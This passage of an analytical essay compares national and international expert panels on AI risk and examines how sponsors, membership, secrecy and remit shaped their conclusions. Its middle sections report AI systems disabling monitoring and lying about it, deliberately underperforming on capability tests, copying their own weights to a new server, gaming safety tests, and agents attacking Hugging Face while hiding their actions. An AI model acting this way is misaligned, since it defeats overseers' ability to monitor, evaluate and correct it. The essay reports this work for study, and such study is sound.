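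By the time of the hearing, events had supported Bengio's view of the pace of progress. OPECST's president, Stéphane Piednoir, said that some developments were arriving faster than the office had imagined. Patrick Pérez, the head of the French AI laboratory Kyutai, said that within a year language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computing institute, listed loss of control among the practical problems raised by AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

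Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher, took part in both inquiries. In 2017 he told the rapporteurs that machines were still far from human intelligence and that talk of transcending humanity was ideology. In 2026, as a member of OPECST's scientific council, he asked whether humans would always be able to control AI, though he still doubted that language models really reasoned.

### The European Union's two drafts

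In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. It published draft ethics guidelines that December and the final version in April 2019.

The draft included a short passage on "potential longer-term concerns", in which the group named artificial consciousness, machines that act as moral agents and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote that these were speculative and probably very unlikely, but that the harm could be very great. In a note to readers, it said the passage had been highly controversial among its members and asked for comments.

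The group kept the passage in the final version but weakened it. It still recommended regular assessments because the effects could be so large, but it moved the examples into a footnote and added there that many people considered them unrealistic. It also moved all its "critical concerns" from the opening chapter on ethical principles to a section of examples near the end.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, described the drafting in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when the final text appeared. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning researcher at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drawing up "red lines", things that Europe should never do with AI. Their proposals included bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on governments scoring their citizens. According to Metzinger, the chairman asked him to remove the words "non-negotiable", and then industry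 representatives and other members insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". He called the result ethics washing, though he also considered the guidelines the best available anywhere.

Metzinger saw the negotiations, but he had also lost the argument. The published drafts can't confirm his explanation, because the December version already used the milder phrase "critical concerns". Bergmann, who also took part in the work, was a company employee, which complicates the account of industry against ethics. According to the final guidelines, the members supported the overall framework but didn't necessarily agree with every statement, which fits a compromise reached under pressure from any side.

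The same group returned to the proposals in June 2019, when it recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain kinds of social scoring. The long-term concerns reappeared in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025. The code lists loss of control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess.

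The AI Act also created a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of any AI provider. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. This gives it more influence over enforcement than PCAST or JASON has, though the Commission still decides what to do. The Commission issued the panel's rules in March 2025 and took applications for up to 60 places that summer, too late for the panel to help write the code.

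### China's expert committee

China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up a national expert committee on AI governance in 2019, chaired by Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University. That June the committee published eight principles for responsible AI, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance". Under the last of these, it called for continuing research into the possible risks of more advanced AI, which was about as far as the European group had gone two months earlier.

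Another principle was that AI should be safe and controllable. The committee was writing about transparency, reliability and supervision, which is closer to what "controllable" means in AI safety than to what it often means in Chinese technology policy, which is not depending on foreign suppliers. In 2021 the committee wrote more explicitly, in a set of ethical norms, that people must be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI must always remain under human control.

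In September 2024 a different body, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which raised the possibility that future AI could copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. Government specialists, research institutes and companies worked on this version together, so it's more a statement of official policy than independent advice.

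Outsiders have limited evidence for judging how independent the Chinese advisers were. The ministry chose the committee, and the public has no disputed drafts, court-ordered emails or accounts by dissenting members comparable to those for the EU group and the NSCAI. Unanimous texts could reflect real agreement or members' reluctance to disagree publicly with their sponsor.

Xue, Bengio and many others co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* about managing extreme risks from AI. Zeng Yi, another member of the committee, signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At least two members therefore took the danger seriously in public, alongside people from other countries. This makes it less likely that the official language about control was only for show, but it is not enough to establish whether the government acted on their advice.

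### How far countries can be compared

The fairest comparison is among four reports written within about six months of each other by White House officials for the president's office, the British office for the chief scientific adviser, JASON for the defence department and OPECST for the French parliament. None of the four groups considered superintelligence an urgent problem, and the British office did not raise it among the risks. The groups would probably have disagreed more if their sponsors had determined their conclusions, so the state of the technology in 2016 probably explains more of the result than their sponsors' interests do.

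However, the four did not form their opinions independently, because leading AI researchers advise many governments. Bengio reviewed the British discussion paper, gave evidence to the French parliament and led the international report that Britain sponsored. When several countries' panels agree, they may be repeating the same few people's views.

Differences between countries are no easier to interpret. The British paper of 2023 was far more open to the possibility of existential risk than the French report of 2017, but ChatGPT was released between the two. The 2023 paper was also far more open to that possibility than a 2016 report from the same British office. A fair test of national influence would compare panels with the same remit in the same year. Even then, their members might disagree for other reasons, as Lighthill and his own council's computing panel did.

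## What the international scientific panels concluded

Advisers in different countries often hear from the same few researchers. Since 2023, two international panels have brought many of those researchers together to review published studies for dozens of governments. Britain launched the first, the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads. The United Nations later created the second, which he co-chairs. Both panels have reported growing evidence that AI systems can evade human control, but neither has said how likely a serious loss of control is.

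### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Britain had prepared its own paper on frontier AI for the summit. Bengio's team published an interim version of the report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

The latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The team then sent a combined draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an expert panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept.

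The nominees could give only technical feedback, so a government that disliked a sentence about loss of control could argue against it but not veto it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

The secretariat has nine people at Britain's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. This gives Britain more opportunity than other governments to influence the work informally, although the writers have full discretion over the text.

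The international report does not endorse policies. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published on his website, Bengio wrote that the interim version contained no policy recommendations, "as requested". The 2026 edition likewise explains that keeping AI out of critical systems could mean losing benefits and that letting it in could increase the danger, but leaves the choice to governments. Journalists sometimes miss this. A picture caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) said that the report had pushed for tighter regulation.

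### Loss of control in three editions

| Edition | What loss of control means | What it would require | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | People become unable to restrain advanced AI agents, even plainly harmful ones | Technical failures, together with social pressure to hand decisions to machines | Too weak to be a serious danger |
| January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and there is no clear way to regain it | Much greater abilities, used in ways that undermine control | Still too weak, but making modest progress |
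| February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that makes this possible | Still too weak, but showing early signs in laboratories |

Much of the evidence in Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) was theoretical. Mathematicians had studied idealised agents that plan well and pursue a fixed goal. Many of these agents would resist interference and gather resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. For example, an agent cannot finish its task if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The report cautioned that real systems might not behave like these idealised agents.

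In 2024, some experts dismissed the danger, some expected it, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. The three groups had no agreed way to estimate its likelihood.

The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann et al., 2025), distinguished active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, AI systems work against the people overseeing them. A passive loss resembles the overreliance that British officials described in 2023. The report also had more experiments to cite. In a passage quoted by the House of Lords Library, it said some systems had "begun to display rudimentary versions" of abilities that undermine oversight. Experts still disagreed in much the same way as before.

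After the team finished writing, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a model that did much better than earlier ones on difficult tests of programming and reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about the results. Partly to avoid such gaps, the team issued two short updates in late 2025. The October update covered new abilities and included early evidence that models could detect when they were being tested. The November update covered safeguards and how companies manage risk.

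### The evidence in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition has the most experimental evidence on loss of control. In one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what they had done. In other studies, models scored worse than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one case, a model copied files to a new server after researchers had presented them as its own code and weights.

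Bengio and colleagues described two ways a system can become misaligned, or inclined to act against people's intentions. First, people may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system can learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

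Neither example is dangerous in itself, and the writers noted the models' limits. To spread by themselves, models would have to rent cloud computers, but they could not reliably pass the identity checks. They also lost track of long tasks, and when they misbehaved they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A real loss of control would require several advanced abilities to work together for a long time outside a laboratory.

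The report includes the setting as a third condition because the same model can be much more dangerous in one job than another. An agent with access to cloud computers has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot doesn't have. This condition is also useful to governments because they can restrict what a system may do without knowing exactly how it works.

Experts still disagreed about the overall danger. Some thought AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others thought it would never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributed the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. It cited works on both sides but did not estimate how many experts held each view.

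The biggest change since 2025 was that safety tests had become less reliable. Models now regularly recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until a system was in use.

The team also narrowed the report to risks at the frontier, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the new UN panel would cover the broader subjects. The chapter on loss of control now deals only with active loss, and another chapter covers some of the effects of overreliance. Readers who compare the editions could therefore mistake these changes in scope for changes in the team's judgment of the risks.

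### American support

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated experts, including China but not the United States, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Bengio told *Time* that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

This made little difference to the expertise available. The writers included people from Princeton, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It matters more for the report's purpose, because governments created the report so that they could argue about policy from the same facts. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, no longer formally supports it.

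### The United Nations panel

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members. Its chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body's final report, paid more attention to who had a say in governing AI than to loss of control. It found that 118 countries were not taking part in any of seven major international initiatives.

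The advisory body recommended a permanent scientific panel. It did not recommend a powerful international agency, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. According to the UN, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Guterres's office had chosen them from more than 2,600 applicants. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. Two of the members are American, two are Chinese, and the others come from 35 more countries. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

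The panel must assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, without prescribing policies. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's remit, so the panel can't study the autonomous weapons that the Defense Science Board wrote about, or whether military systems could escalate a crisis.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) met in March, and the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. Some of the text shows signs of haste. For instance, the summary compares jobs in 2018 with those in 1945, but a later chapter gives the earlier year as 1940 and specifies that the figure is for the United States.

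The panel found that there were no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions. It wrote that the risk of losing control grows "significantly" as people give AI more freedom to act. It also found that existing oversight could not adequately detect systems that hide their abilities or only pretend to share their developers' aims. Bengio told reporters that science could not rule out catastrophic harm as AI improved, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

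These findings are similar to those of the International AI Safety Report, but the UN panel said much less about disagreement among experts. Its main passages on loss of control don't mention the experts who consider the danger implausible, and its examples of questions that science cannot yet answer with confidence don't include loss of control. This is a weakness, since part of the panel's job is to document disagreements.

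The similarity is also weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the UN panel repeatedly cited the International AI Safety Report and had members who had worked on it. Besides Bengio, these included Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who had been senior advisers on the 2026 edition.

### The brief on AI agents

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The members used the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and other research. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are the three conditions from the February edition.

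The panel considered two explanations. The simpler one was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem that better security could fix. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. If so, stronger barriers may work for a while, but future agents might understand and plan around them.

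The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This is much broader than the February definition because it includes cases where control is easy to regain. A group of agents that were out of control for a weekend could meet the UN definition but not the February one. The different definitions may partly explain the difference in tone between the two documents, although the new evidence was important too.

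The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a summary of the brief, calls the attack a warning about one possible route to a severe loss of control. The panel did not claim that the attack was itself such a loss, and it gave no probability or date for one. It also avoided the mistake, which JASON came close to making in 2017, of treating this uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable.

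### Criticisms and replies

Some critics think this kind of advice is alarmist. JD Vance, the American vice president, said at the Paris summit of February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Bengio's team had prepared the first full edition of its report for that summit, but Vance was criticising a general attitude rather than any finding in the report. The team can reply that it included sceptics. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser in 2026, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned about human extinction, were also senior advisers.

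The opposite objection is that the panels are too cautious, because they describe a possible catastrophe and then recommend nothing. Their defence is that governments with different policies would be less likely to accept shared evidence if it came with recommendations. Members can still give their own opinions. Two days after the UN brief appeared, Bengio called uncontrolled AI an "unprecedented threat" and urged governments to act in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. The rules allow this, but some readers will find it hard to separate his campaigning from his role as neutral chair.

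Bengio also has a research interest in one of the proposed solutions. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build trustworthy AI that has no goals of its own, and the 2026 edition lists that approach as promising. The edition lists many other promising approaches too, so this is not strong evidence of bias.

The complaint that the panels are too slow is harder to answer. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025. At that time, the length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, if the next edition comes out in February 2027, 14 months after the cutoff, agents will be able to complete tasks four times as long. Progress in 2026 was faster than that. The short updates and UN briefs help, and the brief on the Hugging Face attack took only about two months. The UN panel's next annual report is due for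 a conference in May 2027.

Other critics worry about who funds the UN panel. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel's published donor list includes Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

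Some UN panel members also work for technology companies, including Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The panel's promise of independence covers instructions from governments and other outside sources, but a member can share an employer's outlook without being told to. The brief criticized OpenAI, so the panel was probably not protecting that company, but a donor or member who wanted stricter rules might have welcomed the criticism.

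### Reviewing evidence about something that has not happened

Reviews of research work best when the events in question are common. Doctors can combine many trials of a drug because thousands of patients have taken it. There are no past cases of a permanent loss of control over AI to count, so reviewers have to divide the risk into parts and look for evidence about each, which the three conditions in the 2026 edition help them do.

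A single careful experiment can show that a behaviour is possible, as one did when researchers watched models disable a monitoring system. But the researchers had set up the situation and told the models to succeed at any cost, so the experiment does not show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a striking failure than many uneventful tests.

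The same evidence can support very different forecasts. A reader who gives each of the three conditions a 50% chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones have been, gets a 12.5% chance of all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A reader who gives each a 10% chance gets 0.1%, which is 125 times lower. No experiment in the review proves either reader wrong. The panels were therefore right not to present a probability as a scientific finding, although policymakers still have to make a rough judgement of the odds.

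Reassuring test results are also hard to interpret if models can recognise tests. If one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass a certain test, and dangerous ones fail it 90% of the time, then a model that passes has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models usually recognise the test and fail it just 10% of the time, the chance is about 9%, barely lower than the 10% before the test. Reviewing more tests of the same kind would not solve this. Researchers would need evidence that a model cannot easily fake, such as measurements of its internal activity or records of what it does when it has no reason to suspect a test.

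## Whether membership, secrecy, sponsors and remit changed the conclusions

Nine reports from two short periods allow a rough test of whether membership, secrecy, sponsors and remit changed the conclusions. Among them, a report's remit best predicts whether it discussed AGI at all, and its sponsor's business best predicts what it recommended. For the reports that did discuss AGI, the views of AI researchers at the time predict what they said about it better than any of the four factors.

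### Nine reports side by side

Reports written around the same time are the fairest to compare because the technology was roughly the same. Five came out between June 2016 and March 2017, when the most prominent recent advance was a program that played Go. Four came out between October 2023 and September 2024, after ChatGPT. The NSCAI's final report of 2021 falls between the two groups, with no other report close to it in date.

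| Report | Membership | Openness | Sponsor | Remit | View of AGI | Main recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | 59 people, mostly from defence, research centres and consulting | Closed meetings, full report public | Pentagon acquisition office | Wider military use of autonomy | Hardly discussed | Adopt autonomy faster and make it trustworthy |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Government officials | Public workshops and comments | White House | AI and public policy | At least decades away | More research, adapted rules, watch for milestones |
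| Government Office for Science, 2016 | Officials, after consulting experts | Private seminar, public report | Chief scientific adviser | Government use of AI over three to five years | Not discussed among the risks | Consider safeguards for automated decisions |
| JASON, 2017 | Unnamed scientists who choose their own colleagues | Private meetings, public report | Pentagon research office | Progress towards AGI | No sign of a breakthrough | Spend modestly on AGI, make AI reliable |
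| de Ganay and Gillot, 2017 | Two politicians, after consulting experts | Public report | French parliament | AI in general | Imminent superintelligence a fantasy, long run uncertain | Avoid excessive legal limits, calm public fears |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Officials, after consulting experts | Private consultation, public paper | British government | Future risks of frontier AI | Dates from 2025 to never; existential threat not ruled out | Prepare for several futures |
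| PCAST, 2024 | Ten council members, half from companies | Livestreamed meeting, public report | White House | AI in scientific research | No main finding on it | Shared computing, data and models |
| International AI Safety Report, interim, 2024 | Independent writers, government nominees as advisers | Private drafting, public report | Britain, for the participating states | Evidence on general-purpose AI | Experts disagree about loss of control | None, by design |
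| UN advisory body, 2024 | 39 people from government, business and universities | Private drafting, public report | UN secretary-general | Governing AI internationally | Little attention to loss of control | Create a permanent scientific panel |

### What the advisers thought about AGI

Three of the five early groups gave an opinion on when general AI or superintelligence might arrive, and all three thought it was not close. Officials who held public workshops wrote the White House report, scientists who met in private wrote JASON's, and two politicians wrote the French one, so neither membership nor openness is likely to have decided the answer.

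No named author of the early reports was known for warning about advanced AI. Stuart Russell spoke to JASON, and Nick Bostrom spoke to the French politicians, but neither wrote the conclusions. By contrast, Bengio had warned publicly about the dangers before Britain chose him to lead the international report. AI systems were also more capable by then than in 2016, so the comparison can't show whether his earlier concern or the newer systems explain the difference in conclusions.

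The remit is a better guide to whether the advisers raised the subject at all. JASON's sponsor asked about AGI, and the White House and French advisers had questions broad enough to include it. The British office left it out in 2016, when it was looking only three to five years ahead, but discussed it at length in 2023, when it was writing about future risks. PCAST had to write about scientific research, and none of its main findings concerned loss of control. The Defense Science Board fits this pattern less well, because its remit allowed it to examine disasters but it hardly did.

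The opinions of AI researchers explain what advisers concluded, once they had raised the risks of advanced AI, better than membership, secrecy, sponsors or remit do. The researchers JASON quoted as seeing no imminent threat belonged to a panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, and the National Science and Technology Council cited the same panel's 2016 report. JASON's unusual requirement that an AGI have "long-term goals and intent" matches the panel's wording, so JASON may have taken part of its definition from the panel. By 2023 leading researchers were disagreeing in public about whether AI could cause human extinction, and the British and international reports described that disagreement.

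Researchers' opinions explain the advisers' views on timing better than they explain why some advisers dismissed the danger. In the survey that the National Science and Technology Council cited, 80% of the researchers expected human-level AI eventually, and most expected it to surpass people after that. The survey was a reasonable basis for calling the danger distant, but not for calling people who worried about it uninformed. The three early groups shared a belief about timing but drew different lessons from it. The White House officials wrote that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, while JASON dismissed the matter and the French politicians wanted to reassure the public.

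Researchers' views influenced the reports, but the advisers chose which researchers to believe. The White House officials, for example, put a consensus in their main text and the wide range of expert opinion in a footnote.

### What they recommended

The recommendations match the sponsor's responsibilities much more closely. The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to use autonomy faster, PCAST told the White House to give scientists more computing power, and the UN's advisers told the UN to set up a panel. This is partly unavoidable, because sponsors ask for advice they can act on.

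The sponsor most clearly affected what advisers counted as a harm. JASON wrote that replacing soldiers' jobs with machines "is a benefit, not an economic or social harm", and the Defense Science Board also counted fewer troops in danger as an advantage. The White House officials worried that automation would hurt low-paid workers most and widen inequality. De Ganay and Gillot wanted retraining and lifelong education for people whose work would change. The advisers could have reached these views honestly, since it is good to keep a soldier out of a minefield. But a reader who saw only the two Pentagon reports would not learn that AI's effect on jobs was a problem.

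JASON's sponsor was keen to develop AGI, but JASON advised spending little on it. This is the best evidence that sponsors did not simply get the answers they wanted. The sponsor could still influence the study, because even a panel that chooses its own members can depend on its sponsor for much of what it hears. JASON thanked David Han, an official in the sponsor's office, for arranging the briefings, and wrote that the speakers' views had "shaped the perspective of this report".

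Advice on supporting AI research hardly varied. Five of the nine groups wanted the government to support more of it or improve the resources for it: the defence board, the White House officials, JASON, the French politicians and PCAST. The defence board proposed $25 million a year for a single project to plan air attacks faster. The National Science and Technology Council saw "a strong case" for adding to the roughly $1.1 billion the government spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. The National Science Foundation and the Defense Department sat on its subcommittee and would probably have handled much of the extra money.

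Differences in membership can't explain the advice that such different panels shared. They may have agreed because they were right, or because they had a common interest in research budgets. ALPAC and Lighthill show that advisers sometimes recommend spending less, though neither panel consisted mainly of people then working in the field.

### Why the comparison cannot settle the question

Nine cases are too few to rule out coincidence. Three of the five early groups gave a view on when AGI might arrive and two did not. If a coin toss put each of the five reports in one of two categories, 2 of the 32 possible results would match that division exactly, one of them with the categories reversed, so the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 16. With four factors assigned this way, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. A pattern in five reports is therefore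 little more than a reason to look further.

The effects of these factors are also hard to separate, because the sponsor usually chooses both the question and the people who answer it. In a history of its first 60 years, the Defense Science Board explained that it selected members for their standing in subjects that included military operations, manufacturing and the acquisition process. The acquisition office could therefore expect practical advice on buying when it asked the board about autonomy. If the resulting report favours buying more, nobody can say whether the sponsor, the members or the question was responsible.

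The panels also drew on some of the same people, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation briefed both the Defense Science Board and JASON. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory and Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research advised the board's study and then briefed JASON. William Press, who co-wrote the Stanford panel's 2016 report, later sat on PCAST. Robert Work and Steve Chien briefed the Defense Science Board in 2015 and became commissioners of the NSCAI three years later.

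A government could run a much better test fairly cheaply by drawing up one list of qualified people, dividing them at random between two panels, and giving both panels the same question. If the panels disagreed, the choice of members would have to be part of the reason. A second pair of panels, with similar members but different remits, would test the effect of the remit. None of the governments covered here appears to have tried this with AI.

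### The reports that outsiders cannot read

All nine reports in the table are public, so the table can't show what secret reports conclude. If officials are more willing to release some conclusions than others, the public reports could differ greatly from the full set. Suppose a sponsor receives five alarming studies and five reassuring ones, and releases one alarming study and four reassuring ones. Then 80% of the public studies are reassuring, although half of all the studies were alarming.

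*DSB Reports*, the Defense Science Board's list of its own studies, gives some idea of how much the public cannot read. In June 2025 it listed 24 studies from 2020 onwards. The public could open a full report or final product for only five of them, and only an executive summary for another 18. Most of the full reports for 2000 to 2009 are open, but the older part of the list may omit classified work.

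The Pentagon ordered the remaining study, *Balancing Security, Reliability, and Technological Advantage in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023. The task force finished, and the Defense Science Board dates its final briefing to February 2025, but only people with a government access card can open it, and there is no public summary. Because the remit included preventing unintended harm, the study might contain the board's first serious discussion of AI disasters, but it might also be another report about adopting AI faster.

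JASON's record has similar gaps, since about half of its studies are closed to the public. There is no evidence that the Pentagon withholds AI reports because they are alarming. Many of the missing pages probably describe weapons, enemy capabilities and weaknesses that any government would keep secret. But outsiders can't check this, and the public reports may not be a fair sample of what the advisers think.

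### What studies of drug committees add

Measuring how members' interests affect a panel's conclusions requires many similar decisions, recorded votes and disclosures of who paid whom. Drug committees provide this evidence, but AI panels provide almost none of it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than 30 advisory committees, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), and their outside experts often vote on whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell.

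*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 FDA advisory committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting member or consultant disclosed a financial tie to an affected company, such as shares or consulting fees. The FDA excluded members in only 1% of cases. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure, but its sources were public transcripts that anyone could check.

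For the votes, the researchers used 76 meetings at which members had answered a yes-or-no question about a particular drug. They dropped the unanimous votes and compared members who had ties with colleagues at the same meeting who had none:

| Member's tie | Meetings compared | Relative likelihood of voting for the drug | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affected company | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |
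| A competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| The drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |

A figure of 1.10 means that if 50% of the members without ties voted for a drug, about 55% of those with ties would. The result for ties to the maker is too uncertain to show an effect in either direction.

Members with ties to a competitor were friendlier to a drug, which seems odd. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might screen out the worst ties to the maker, or that any tie might be a sign of a favourable attitude to the industry. They checked the result for competitors with a simulation that repeated the votes 100,000 times, assuming that members with such ties voted like their colleagues at the same meeting. The members had actually cast 36 votes for the drugs, compared with an expected 29.5 and a range of 23.5 to 34.5 that chance alone would usually produce.

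Leaving out everyone with one of these ties would not have changed any committee's decision, though it would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4. But in a 2005 vote on three related painkillers, just outside the study period, the committee would have recommended taking two of them off the market if members who had consulted for the makers had been left out. Of those members' votes, 93% were favourable, compared with 56% of the other votes.

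A larger study found that the kind of tie mattered. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the maker's favour that members without ties had. For members who sat on advisory boards only for the maker, the odds were 4.97 times those of members without ties. If members without ties split evenly, about 60% of the first group and 83% of the second would vote in the maker's favour. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with none.

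These figures still don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may hire experts who already like their drugs. Results also depend on how researchers count ties. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, a study in the Journal of Law and Economics, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow measure, and the opposite using a broader one. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, had a clearer effect. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence about members. Among public speakers, however, those with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of speaking in a drug's favour.

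The drug studies make it plausible that financial interests influence AI advice too, but their figures can't be applied to AI panels, because a drug committee votes on one product while an AI panel negotiates a long text about a whole industry. One stubborn chair might influence a text more than a vote, or a few objectors might be able to remove a biased sentence.

Pham-Kanter's reassuring result for members with mixed ties may not apply either. A drug's approval can help its maker and hurt a rival, so a member with ties to both has interests that partly cancel out. Cheap electricity, public money for chips and light regulation could help nearly every AI company, so the interests of the technology executives on the 2026 PCAST may reinforce one another on these issues. The result for public speakers may also be relevant, because AI panels get much of their information from company briefings.

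### Three theories of science advice

Scholars of science advice doubt that advisers would simply report facts if no one biased them. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff studied American regulators' scientific advisers and found that they and the agencies constantly negotiated which questions were scientific and which were policy. The label matters because experts have authority over scientific questions, while officials can claim policy questions for themselves. Jasanoff thought advice often worked best when both sides could adjust the boundary between science and policy, and she did not regard this negotiation as cheating.

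Jasanoff's account predicts that AI advisers will put an awkward question on whichever side of the line between science and policy suits their task. The reports fit this well. JASON, which normally declines to advise on policy, treated the claim that AI poses an existential threat as a technical error, even though how much to worry about an unlikely disaster is partly a question of values. The Defense Science Board put similar warnings under "cultural objections" and so did not have to test them. The international panel assessed the evidence and left the choices to governments. But every report has to draw the line somewhere, so it is hard to imagine one that would prove Jasanoff wrong.

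Stephen Hilgartner compared advice to theatre in *Science on Stage* (2000), a study of three National Academy of Sciences projects on diet and health. The public sees a finished report in which a respected body presents a single view, while the arguments and compromises stay backstage. Critics often attack a report by exposing what happened backstage. When an Academy board reported in 1980 that healthy people did not need to eat less cholesterol, critics publicized some members' links to the food industry. A few years later, the Academy declined to publish a draft on recommended vitamin intakes after its authors and reviewers could not agree.

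If this account is right, disputes should be hard to see in the published AI reports and easier to see in drafts, emails and minutes. The record mostly fits. JASON named no authors. The disputes over the EU's guidelines are visible mainly because a member dissented, and those over the NSCAI's independence mainly because of a lawsuit. The Defense Science Board's study opens with a letter in which the board's chairman, Craig Fields, endorses every recommendation. The board also lists him among the study's members, so he was partly endorsing his own work.

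The International AI Safety Report fits Hilgartner's account less well, because it describes the experts' disagreement openly. Hilgartner could answer that showing disagreement is also a way to win trust, which may be true, but readers still learn that the experts disagree.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles that experts can choose. A *pure scientist* publishes findings and takes no interest in their use. A *science arbiter* answers factual questions from decision-makers. An *issue advocate* argues for a particular policy, and an *honest broker* sets out a range of policies so that others can choose. Pielke thought the first two roles suit problems where people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain, such as whether to shelter from an approaching tornado. Where values conflict and the facts are uncertain, experts who claim to stick to science may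 end up advocating a policy without saying so.

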